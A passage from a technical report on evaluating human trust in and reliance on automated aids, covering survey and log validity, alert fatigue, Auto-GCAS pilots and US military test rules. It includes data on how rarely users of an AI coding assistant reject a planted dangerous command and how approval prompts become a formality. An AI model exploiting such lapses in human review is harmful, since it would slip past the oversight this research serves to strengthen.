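The analysts could have different starting points for ordinary reasons. A and D followed the aid more often than B and C, perhaps because they were less confident in their own skill. A gave the lowest trust scores, but may give any system a low score. Neither trait necessarily affects how an analyst reacts when the aid improves.

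This explanation fits the published results well. The correlations in Patton's average compare different people, whereas the experiments in which trust and reliance rose together compared a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* found that operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, so the ratings should change when an aid gets better or worse. Patton also cites a study by Moray and colleagues in which reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. A better aid could therefore raise everyone's trust without changing how much they differ in self-confidence.

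However, most of this evidence consists of group averages. Trust could rise in half the operators and reliance in the other half, and both averages would still go up. To show that trust and reliance move together in each person, researchers need repeated trust scores from the same operators and enough of their logged decisions from around the time of each score.

### Whether to measure trust at all

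Science X's *Trust is not the answer* (2024) describes Matthew Bolton's article "Trust is Not a Virtue", which challenges the emphasis on fostering trust in automation and AI. Bolton, a systems engineer at the University of Virginia, thinks engineers should study behaviour and its direct causes rather than trust. These causes include how reliable, transparent and usable a system is. For example, if analysts skip the raw image because it takes a minute to load, an engineer can find the delay in the log and fix it without a trust questionnaire.

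Patton's third experiment partly supports him, since trust no longer predicted use once the number of ships was in the model. Lee and See defend the concept, arguing that researchers have found it meaningful in workplaces and laboratories, that it can be measured consistently, and that people tend to rely on automation they trust. Patton's later review found weak correlations, which make that last claim doubtful when comparing individuals.

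A better defence is that trust mediates the effect of an aid's reliability on behaviour, meaning that errors lower trust, and the fall in trust accounts for at least part of the change in what people do. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) tested this with 88 people who did a flight task while a secondary system raised alerts. Each person used a 90% reliable version of the system and a 60% reliable one. For some people the errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly misses. Each participant was in either a high-risk or a low-risk group.

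More false alarms reduced compliance, and trust mediated this effect. More misses reduced reliance on the all-clear, but the evidence suggested that trust did not mediate this effect. However, when the researchers looked at separate beliefs about the system, beliefs about its purpose helped to explain compliance, and beliefs about how it worked helped to explain reliance on the all-clear, but only in the high-risk group.

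Trust therefore explained part of people's behaviour under some conditions. Even that is disputable, because the researchers varied the errors and the risk but only measured trust. Repeated false alarms might separately make people stop responding and give lower trust ratings, in which case the lower trust would not have caused the change in behaviour.

Chancey and Handley propose that trust can play this role only when operators face a clear choice and have something at stake. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) criticises many studies for using simplified tasks and leaving out risk. Defenders can therefore argue that weak correlations between trust scores and behaviour often come from settings where people had little need for trust. This objection is reasonable, but if it is right, the correlation should be stronger when mistakes have serious consequences.

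Trust may also matter more for starting to use a system than for using it every day. Patton's warehouse results fit this, because students who never chose the aid had low trust, but trust did not distinguish occasional users from regular ones. She also describes a study by Gefen and colleagues in which trust, but not perceived usefulness, influenced new customers of an online shop. Military work differs greatly from shopping, and operators often cannot refuse an aid. An interaction log would not record the added stress that Patton expects when operators have to depend on an aid they distrust. She expects that they would perhaps also monitor it more, which could leave less attention for other tasks.

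*Trusting Automation* argues that designers should build automation that responds to people and supports an ongoing process of trusting, rather than try to maximise trust or match it to the automation's reliability. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for more naturalistic research, arguing that studies often examine trust too narrowly. Such research could help with the question of stakes, because people at work face real consequences.

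Researchers could help settle the dispute between Bolton and the defenders by measuring operators' trust before a period of work. They could then test whether trust improves predictions of behaviour based on the aid's reliability, the rules, and the operator's workload and self-confidence. If it did not improve predictions for new operators, evaluators would lose little by no longer measuring it.

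Researchers could also try to change trust while keeping beliefs about accuracy the same. They might show two randomly assigned groups the same accuracy figures, but tell only one that the developer had been slow to report an earlier fault. If that group trusted the aid less but used it as before, trust would appear to be a by-product that doesn't affect use. If the group checked more labels, the researchers would need to ask how accurate its members thought the aid was, since they might have stopped believing the figures.

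If trust guides behaviour, trust should change before behaviour does. But in the driving simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers returned to their videos while their trust was still low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust controls attention from moment to moment.

To test whether trust predicts voluntary adoption, a unit could offer an optional aid, ask operators how much they trust it before anyone has used it, and record who switches it on. Defenders should expect trust to predict uptake even among operators who are equally confident in their own skill and expect the same accuracy from the aid, whereas Bolton's position implies that it would not.

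## Validity of both measures over long deployments

An aid may stay in service for years, and acceptance rates or trust scores collected months apart often don't measure the same thing. The vehicles, the software, the staff and their reasons for clicking can all change within six months. Any of these changes can move a figure when operators' reliance on the aid hasn't changed, or keep it steady when their reliance has.

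### Changes in the cases

In a hypothetical unit, analysts accept 96% of the aid's labels on easy images and 76% on hard ones throughout the year. Easy images make up 60% of the total in January and 80% by July, when the skies are clearer.

| | Easy share | Hard share | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 76% = 88% |
| July | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 76% = 92% |

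An evaluator who saw only that the acceptance rate rose from 88% in January to 92% in July might warn the commander about growing complacency, even though the mix of cases changed and operators treat each label as they did before. Applying the same mix to both months corrects for this. With January's mix, July's acceptance rate is still 88%.

A changing mix of easy and hard images can also hide a real change in acceptance. If the easy share fell from 60% to 40% while analysts came to accept 97% of easy labels and 82% of hard ones, overall acceptance would stay at 88%. The monthly figure would not show that the unit was accepting a larger share of labels on hard images, where the aid is most often wrong.

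The rule for sorting images into easy and hard also has to stay fixed. Suppose the evaluator sorts images by the aid's confidence score, and an update that makes the aid more confident moves 200 of every 1,000 images from hard to easy. Analysts accept the aid's labels on 86% of these 200 and on 66% of the 200 that still count as hard. Acceptance then falls from 96% to 93.5% for easy images and from 76% to 66% for hard ones, although analysts treat every image as before. Haze, image resolution and analysts' unaided accuracy are safer ways to sort because updates to the aid don't change them.

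Operators can change the mix of requests they review. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. If a user who rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts writes a rule that removes 500 routine prompts they would have approved, their approval rate drops from 97% to 94%. The drop looks like growing caution, even though the user now lets more commands run without review.

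### Changes in the aid and its operators

A software update can raise acceptance by making the aid right more often. The analyst in the running example adopts 73% of labels unexamined and judges the rest independently. If an update raises the aid's accuracy from 90% to 95%, this analyst's acceptance rate rises from 94% to 95% without any change in working habits. A rise in acceptance would usually worry an evaluator, but here the analyst and aid together have become safer, because the aid makes half as many errors and the analyst therefore confirms half as many wrong labels.

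Updates can also change what the log records. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in a mode where software reviews commands, so the user no longer approves each one. A fall in manual approvals after that date is therefore weak evidence of users' opinions of the assistant.

If an analyst's skill improves, a steady acceptance rate means that reliance has fallen. An analyst who is right 85% of the time alone in January may be right 95% of the time by July. If the acceptance rate is 94% in both months, the share of labels adopted unexamined has fallen from 73% to 57%, the same gap as between the weaker and the better analyst compared earlier. Skill can also fade in people who seldom work without the aid, and a steady rate would then mean that reliance has risen. Evaluators therefore need to collect a new baseline of unaided labels every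 few months.

Staff turnover can reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose a unit has ten analysts. Five accept 80% of labels and five accept 96%, for an average of 88%. Over six months, each analyst's acceptance rate falls by 2 percentage points. In the same period, four of the five analysts with the lower rate leave, and their replacements accept 94%. The unit's average rises to 92.4%, although every analyst who stayed has become more sceptical.

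Turnover affects questionnaires in the same way. Grindley surveyed 38 drone operators and found that those with at least 100 hours of experience in crewed aircraft rated drone systems less trustworthy than the others did. The two groups did not differ in their general tendency to trust automation. If a squadron gradually replaced former pilots with people who had trained only on drones, its average score could rise even if no one changed their mind.

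### Checks that become a formality

Operators may also change how they check once they learn that their checks are being counted. If a unit announced a target for how often operators open the raw image, the verification rate might climb from 50% to 95% while the median time the image stays open drops from 5 seconds to 0.8. That is probably too short to learn anything from the image, so the rate would no longer be a fair sign of checking.

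Approvals can become a formality even without a target. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval of a fiftieth prompt therefore seems to mean less than approval of a fifth, although the two look identical in the log.

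Some of that drop may reflect who was in the group that had already seen 50 prompts. People who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they could make up more of that group, and the company does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. The company also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own software. Even allowing for both points, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for the approval rate to count as evidence of careful review.

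### Three and a half years of clinical alerts

Hospitals and clinics have kept logs of this kind for much longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

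The researchers tested two explanations of alert fatigue. In one, clinicians receive so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they cannot pick out the ones that matter. In the other, clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Only the second predicts that clinicians will accept a new alert less often over time.

The evidence favoured the first explanation. The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Clinicians with an above-median share of repeats accepted 17.0% of their reminders, compared with 25.4% for the rest. After adjusting for other factors, acceptance was 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, and 30% less likely for each additional reminder per visit.

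These are differences between clinicians and are easy to misread as a decline. When the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders month by month, responses to only one peaked early and then dropped. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation in general. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

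A repeated override can also be a consistent decision. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A clinician who has decided that a patient should not have a test has no reason to change their mind because the reminder comes back. Timing may also matter, because the reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically reported dismissing alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for something else.

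The flat yearly acceptance rate does not prove that reliance was stable, because the clinicians and the reminders both changed somewhat from year to year. The median clinician accepted 18.6% of reminders in 2010, 19.6% in 2011, 20.9% in 2012 and 18.6% in the first half of 2013. Over that time, the number of clinicians grew from 55 to 87. Between 93 and 98 reminders were in use in any one year, but 126 were in use at some point. The share of nurse practitioners rose from 11% to 17%, and they were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning.

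Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, so the acceptance rate could hardly have fallen further even if they had become still less attentive to them.

### Experienced users of an AI agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides newer evidence from Claude Code, over months rather than years. It compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. An evaluator who tracked only approvals would conclude that experienced users supervise less.

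But more experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop. Anthropic interprets the change as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Because both rates rose, the two measures together support a different conclusion from either one alone.

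Experienced users intervene more often per turn than beginners, but how much more is open to argument. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that the difference is not large. The rate nearly doubled, but that is four more interruptions per hundred turns. The rate also depends on how long a turn lasts. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long on average, they would interrupt no more often per minute of work than beginners. Some interruptions are also not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or correct the assistant (32%), but in 17% the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

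Automatic approval may have risen partly because the assistant asked for approval of each action by default, and some users took a while to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a possible reason for more interruptions.

The average could also have risen without any individual user changing. Suppose two-thirds of new users are cautious and skip approval in 10% of sessions, while the other third skip it in 40%. The average for new users is 20%. If only the second group keeps using the product long enough to reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%. The increase would look like growing trust but would come entirely from cautious users dropping out. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about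 five a day and is unlikely to resemble the typical new user.

Better software can reduce how often people intervene. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the assistant's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. With fewer mistakes to correct, people can intervene less and still watch just as closely.

### Whether the questions keep their meaning

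Trust scores, unlike log counts, depend on how respondents interpret the questions, and that interpretation can change over a long deployment. In the first week, an analyst may call the vehicle labeller "reliable" because it doesn't crash. After six months, the same analyst may reserve the word for a labeller that works well in haze. The rating can then fall even if the analyst's trust in the labeller hasn't changed.

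A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items mean the same to respondents at different times or in different groups. To test this, researchers model each answer as

rating = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how strongly the item is linked to trust, and the intercept is the rating someone would give at a fixed baseline level of trust. If the rating for "The system is reliable" is 2 + 0.5 × trust, an analyst with a trust level of 6 gives it a 5. If a stricter standard lowers the intercept to 1, the same analyst gives it a 4, even though their trust hasn't changed.

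The test compares increasingly strict versions of the model.

| Type of invariance | What has to stay the same | What evaluators can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly trust is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trust |

Researchers first fit the model to both surveys with separate loadings and intercepts. They then force the loadings to be equal across surveys, then the intercepts too, and check after each step how much worse the model fits. A common rule of thumb is to reject invariance if a standard fit index, which has a maximum of 1, falls by more than 0.01. When the same people answer both surveys, the model also has to allow for individual reactions to particular questions that persist between surveys, such as one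 analyst's dislike of the word "dependable".

If only one questionnaire item has shifted, evaluators can let its intercept differ over time and use the other items to compare average trust. These models are impractical for a small unit because they usually need at least a couple of hundred respondents.

The test also can't detect analysts becoming stricter about every item to a similar degree, because it only detects items whose ratings change differently from the rest. All the ratings fall together, and the model treats the fall as a loss of trust. To detect this, evaluators can also ask analysts to rate a fixed description, for example of an imaginary labeller that mislabels one vehicle in twenty and does worse in haze. Suppose the average rating for the real aid drops from 5.5 to 5.0 between two surveys, while the rating for the imaginary one drops from 5.0 to 4.5. The imaginary aid hasn't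 changed, so the analysts have probably raised their standards. Counting how many analysts rate the real aid above the imaginary one is safer than comparing averages, since it doesn't assume equal steps between ratings.

### Full marks, tired respondents and missing ones

A score at the top of the scale can't rise. If most analysts rate the aid 7 out of 7 in the first survey, their scores will barely change when a better version arrives. The scale can also miss losses of trust, because an analyst who would have given a 10 if the form had allowed it can lose a good deal of trust before choosing a 6. Evaluators should report how many people gave the highest rating, and can add more demanding items, such as whether the analyst would accept the aid's label in haze without opening the image.

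Repeated surveys can make people careless. On the 12-item checklist, an analyst who answers carefully might mark 6 for every trust item and 2 for every distrust item, for a score of 6.0 after the distrust items are reversed. If the same analyst rushes through the fifth survey and marks 6 for every item, the score falls to 4.3, which looks like a loss of trust even though the analyst was only in a hurry. A check for identical answers would catch this, and shorter or less frequent surveys would make it less common.

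Some people stop answering the questionnaire, which can change the average score even if nobody's opinion changes. If 20 of 40 analysts score 6 and the other 20 score 4, the average is 5.0. If 18 of the first group but only 8 of the second return the next form with the same scores, the average rises to 5.4. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the first scores of those who stayed and those who left, which average 5.4 and 4.3 in this example. A gap that wide makes the trend in the unit's average unreliable. Analysing only people who answered both times removes the false rise, but the result then applies to a group that liked the aid more from the beginning.

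### Fighter pilots and an emergency system

The US Air Force has studied trust in a fielded system over several years. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) prevents F-16s from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness under high acceleration. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the system takes control when a collision is imminent, levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system not intervening unnecessarily.

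The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its fleet in September 2014. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, described a planned four-year study of how operational pilots' trust developed, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey in April 2015.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results, which came from interviews with pilots. The pilots generally thought well of the system but kept what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. They attributed faults to hardware problems, and reports of lives saved influenced their trust. The researchers judged this trust appropriate based on what the pilots told them, without comparing it with how the pilots flew.

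*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used a survey of 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system more useful also scored higher on "usage behavior". But the usage score also came from the survey, so the result cannot show whether questionnaires match logs.

It is unclear what a log of reliance on Auto-GCAS would contain, because the system almost never acts, and when it does, the pilot may be unconscious and unable to accept or reject anything. Flight records could show at least three kinds of behaviour.

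| Behaviour | What a flight record could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the system on | The position of the switch | Squadron rules, or never touching the switch |
| Flying closer to the ground | How near the aircraft came to triggering a recovery | Terrain, weather or the mission |
| Letting a recovery finish | The pilot's control inputs while it happens | The pilot is unconscious |

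Leaving the system on is sensible even for a pilot who never expects to need it. Flying closer to the ground is more worrying, because it would mean the pilot was treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. The display includes two arrowheads that move together as a recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it but could also help them fly nearer the limit. Ho and colleagues also found that this kind of cue might change how pilots fly. The system's designers assumed that pilots would go on flying as they always had. An evaluator could test that assumption by comparing safety margins on similar training flights before and after the system was introduced.

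Counting rescues would not help much. In September 2016, two years after the system entered the fleet, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported what was considered the fourth confirmed rescue. With only four rescues, the long-run average per two years could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten, so even a doubling of the true rate might go unnoticed. A rescue also shows that a pilot was in danger, not that the pilot had been relying on the system. The system itself was not constant either, since Air Force Reserve Command describes testers working on fixes for problems found in the field.

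There appears to be no published multi-year study of pilots' logged behaviour with Auto-GCAS. The Air Force may hold one, and unpublished studies of other military aids may exist. Wang and six co-authors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, flown from 2021 to 2023, with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, and used existing models of trust to interpret the trends. But a test campaign has different crews and purposes from an operational unit. Evaluators therefore have to rely on evidence from clinics and software users, and on hypothetical cases, to judge whether interaction logs stay valid over years of military service.

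### Separating real change from artefact

The most direct protection is a set of fixed reference cases. The evaluator keeps images whose correct labels are known, along with the labels the aid gave them, some of which are wrong. Every few months, analysts work through a sample in a training session. The images and labels don't change, so neither the season nor a software update can explain a difference in how often analysts catch the wrong labels. Analysts may remember images, so the evaluator needs several sets of equal difficulty and should give them to different crews in different orders.

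Each round needs enough wrong labels to distinguish a real change from chance. If a unit catches about 80% of them, a change between rounds would have to be about 16 percentage points to stand out with 50 wrong labels per round, or about 8 points with 200. Analysts may also perform better on reference cases than on a night shift, because they recognise the session as a test.

For operational logs, the evaluator can report acceptance separately for each software version and level of difficulty. If a unit changes software in March and sees less haze from April, however, the effects of the update and the weather will still be hard to separate, because few cases will show the old version in clear weather. Staggering the update removes much of this difficulty. Suppose half the crews, chosen at random, get the new version in March and the rest in June. Between February and May, acceptance rises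 from 88% to 93% in the first group and from 88% to 91% in the second. The 3-point rise that both groups share comes from something other than the update, such as the weather, and the update accounts for roughly the other 2 points in the first group.

Staff turnover calls for a model of change within each operator. In its simplest form, it is

reliance of analyst i in month t = aᵢ + bᵢ × t + effect of difficulty + effect of software version + error

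The model gives each analyst a separate starting level, aᵢ, and monthly change, bᵢ. Fitting it to the unit of ten whose average acceptance rate rose to 92.4% would show that the analysts who stayed had become more sceptical, because a newcomer's high rate would not count as a change in the person who left. Evaluators could also use it to distinguish Claude Code users who came to approve more automatically from those who had always done so and stayed longer. They can fit the same model to trust scores if respondents still understand the questionnaire in the same way.

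The model needs several months of data from each analyst, with enough decisions each month to keep random error small. It also can't separate influences that always change together. If everyone joined the unit in January and received the update in March, evaluators couldn't tell afterwards whether experience, season or software had changed the analysts' behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to arrange staggered updates before deployment, and record when each operator started using the aid.

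## Combining logs and questionnaires in a military field evaluation

In 2023, the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people work with them. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a system performs. The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory took on the Center's work on AI-enabled weapons, and by 2025 it had collected trust measures from 114 soldiers.

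### What the Army measured

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems and handled the equipment | After each system |
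| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After using them |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Operated new systems in mock battles over three weeks | Up to four times, from before training to after the last mission |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and an AI mission planner in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
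| Live fire | 24 | Trained to drop practice rounds from a drone or fire the robot's gun | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

The researchers report measuring reliance only in the virtual environment. For the force-on-force exercise, they spent a month with the soldiers, clipped audio recorders and body cameras to their uniforms and filmed the missions. The recordings capture a lot of behaviour, but someone has to watch them and decide what counts as relying on a drone before comparing them with a survey. The overview gives no results for reliance and no correlation with the survey answers, so it doesn't show whether soldiers who reported more trust used the weapons differently.

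The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire because it considered existing trust scales too general for weapons in battle. With advice from staff at the West Point military academy, it asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. This makes the questions concrete, but the answers also depend on the buddy, so a soldier who moved to a better squad might rate the same robot lower.

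A factor analysis of answers from three of the events, which involved 67 soldiers, produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was dangerous or negligent, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because positive statements about trust counted against trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. Because there were so few respondents and they rated different machines, the factors could easily change in the next sample. Until a revised version does better, an evaluator would be safer using an established short scale and adding a few questions about the task.

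### Which measures suit aircrew

*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten years of research to find measures that would work with military aircrew. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated how suitable each measure would be in practice. The review recommended 28 measures, recommended another 23 with caution and rejected six.

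The later Army study of 17 aviators summarises the ratings by type. According to Ranes and colleagues, behavioural measures were the highest in quality and the most suitable. The highly recommended ones were response time, complying with the automation's recommendations, delegating a task to it, intervening to take control, and relying on it, which the review defined as making no attempt to override it. The two best-rated questionnaires were a short scale of general propensity to trust automation and the familiar 12-item checklist. The review considered questionnaires practical before a mission or straight after it.

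These ratings are expert opinions about what would work, and the review calls for tests in operational settings. The 17 aviators filled in both of the top-rated questionnaires, and neither questionnaire predicted what they did in the simulator. A questionnaire can evidently suit a cockpit and still be a poor guide to behaviour there. The earlier publication also defined "reliance" as not overriding the automation, while the later one defined it as the time the automation was switched on. A test plan that borrows the term should therefore include the definition.

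*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reports a second Army experiment that collected questionnaire scores, reliance and dwell together. In it, 24 aviators used a simulator in which the automation took over a task with or without their agreement. When the handover was voluntary, the aviators' reliance was better calibrated and they spent less effort watching tasks the automation was already handling. A display that explained what the automation was doing did not detectably raise trust on its own, and it increased workload. A field log should therefore record whether the operator chose to use the aid, because the same minutes of use can mean different things.

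### What US test rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, although it does not yet cover generative AI. Under the manual, testers must consider "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors".

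Confidence is close to trust, but the manual does not specify how to measure it, and its list of things to evaluate omits reliance. A tester could plausibly cover the first item with a questionnaire alone. The item on unexpected behaviour is harder to cover, because users' opinions are a poor substitute for observing what they do when the system goes wrong. The list includes response time, but this refers to how fast the system responds to the user.

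The manual's data requirements mostly concern the AI model. For example, test plans must track versions of the model and its data, and testers must document unexpected outcomes in operation. An evaluator needs those records to interpret an interaction log, but they do not include the operator's decisions. A requirement to record those decisions would fit naturally in the human-machine teaming strategy and the monitoring plan, both of which the manual makes compulsory.

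The Department of Defense manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". The aeromedical researchers found several physiological measures suitable for aircrew but left them out of their trust analysis because they track arousal, which makes them better measures of stress than of trust. Heart rate may still be useful in a field evaluation as a sign of workload, which did predict whether the aviators accepted help.

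The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) names "calibrated trust" and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing "will be critical to avoid costly rework". It also urges test teams to get involved early, which matters for logging because the evaluator may have to pay for a software change later if nobody asks the supplier to record, for example, when an analyst opens the raw image. The slide deck *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) makes a non-binding proposal to score a programme partly on whether its requirements "specify capabilities for activity logging and system auditing".

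The department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI comes closest to a combined design. Mezzacappa and colleagues quote its promise of a test framework that integrates "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". Testers still have to work out how to combine the monitoring and the feedback.

### What to record

The log entry for detection 412 contains the label, the analyst's response, the times and the views opened. Interpreting this information in a field evaluation requires further records.

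| Record | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| The original image, and the label exactly as the analyst saw it | To re-review the case later, or run corrected software on it |
| Whether using the aid was optional | To avoid mistaking obedience for a choice |
| What the analyst viewed before the label appeared | To credit checks that the label could not have influenced |
| Labels waiting and other tasks in progress | To see whether checking falls when the analyst is busy |
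| Image quality, measured without the aid | To compare hazy images with hazy images after a software update |
| Areas viewed where the aid marked nothing | To study reliance on the all-clear |
| The reason for any missing response | To avoid counting a lost connection as agreement |

Even this log would not show what the analyst would have decided alone, which the evaluator needs to know to account for chance agreement. The evaluator could hold back the label in a random one in twenty cases until the analyst has entered a first answer. In 1,000 detections, that gives 50 first answers and, at the disagreement rate in the running example, about 11 cases in which the analyst and the aid differ. A unit could collect a useful number of these cases over several months. Where a few seconds' delay could lead to deaths, the evaluator should collect first answers only in training.

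### Finding out what was really there

Later intelligence can show whether some labels were correct, for example when a patrol inspects the vehicle, but those cases are seldom a representative sample. A vehicle that the analyst confirmed as military is more likely to get a second drone pass than one confirmed as civilian, so wrong "military" labels are discovered more often than wrong "civilian" ones. Later reports can also be circular, as when a strike report lists a target as military because the analyst did.

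Blind re-review avoids much of this. The evaluator draws a random sample of cases and gives the images to experienced reviewers without the aid's label or the analyst's decision. Reviewers who saw the label might defer to it, as the analyst may have done. Ideally they also get information that was not available at the time, such as an infrared view, because a decoy that fooled the aid and the analyst may also fool a reviewer who has only the same image.

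The sample has to include labels that the analysts accepted. Suppose a team of ten analysts handles the 1,000 detections, 100 each, and confirms 940 labels, including 77 of the aid's 100 errors. Of the 60 overrides, 23 correct an error and 37 reject a correct label. An evaluator who re-reviewed only the overrides would learn that most of them rejected correct labels, but would miss the 77 wrong labels that the team confirmed.

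Re-reviewing all 60 overrides and a random 200 of the 940 accepted labels would take about a quarter of the work of reviewing everything. If 16 of the 200 were wrong, the evaluator would estimate about 75 wrong labels among the 940, give or take 31. Since the analysts caught another 23 errors, they would have accepted between about 66% and 82% of all the errors in this batch.

That calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of images, they will wrongly fault about 43 of the 863 correct labels that the team accepted and miss about 4 of the 77 wrong ones. A full re-review would then find about 116 accepted errors instead of 77, because the team accepted far more correct labels than wrong ones. Counting a label as wrong only when two reviewers, working separately, both fault it would lower the figure to about 72, provided the two do not tend to make the same mistakes.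 The evaluator can estimate how often reviewers err by mixing in images whose contents are already known.

To check the aid's all-clears, reviewers need a separate sample of imagery in which it marked nothing. This sample has to be large because missed vehicles may be rare. Even if reviewers search 300 unmarked areas and find no vehicles, as many as 1% of such areas could still contain one.

### How many errors an estimate needs

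Even with ground truth for every detection, chance affects how many errors a team accepts in a particular batch. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of errors accepted and n is the number of errors, not the number of detections. For the team, p is 0.77 and n is 100, so the margin is about 8 percentage points either way. An analyst who handled a tenth of the work met only about 10 errors, and for the same acceptance share the margin is about 26 points.

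| Aid's errors in the sample | Margin | Detections if the aid is 90% accurate | Detections if it is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 100 | 1,000 |
| 68 | 10 points | 680 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 8 points | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 272 | 5 points | 2,720 | 27,200 |

The formula is rather crude with only 10 errors. For an analyst who accepted 8 of the 10, a better method puts the plausible long-run acceptance rate between 49% and 94%. If one analyst accepts nine errors and another accepts six, the difference could easily be due to chance.

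The team's margin can also be too narrow if the evaluator wants to know how analysts in general would behave. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so ten people who each met ten errors provide less information than 100 people who each met one. A modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same analyst widens the margin from 8 points to about 11. Adding analysts then narrows the margin more than adding images for the same ten.

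As the last column shows, a very accurate aid makes too few errors in ordinary work for an evaluator to assess one analyst, so the evaluator needs a training session with known errors.

### Surveys tied to events

Researchers can match trust surveys to particular decisions by giving short surveys at known points in the log, instead of one survey at the end of a six-month deployment. The force-on-force exercise is a good model because the platoon that used the armed drone answered surveys before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. If the drone's controls had kept a log, researchers could have compared each change in trust with the missions before and after it.

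For the vehicle labeller, a form of about five questions could ask:

- how far the analyst trusted the labels on clear images and on hazy ones during the last shift
- how confident the analyst was of labelling those images alone
- how busy the shift was
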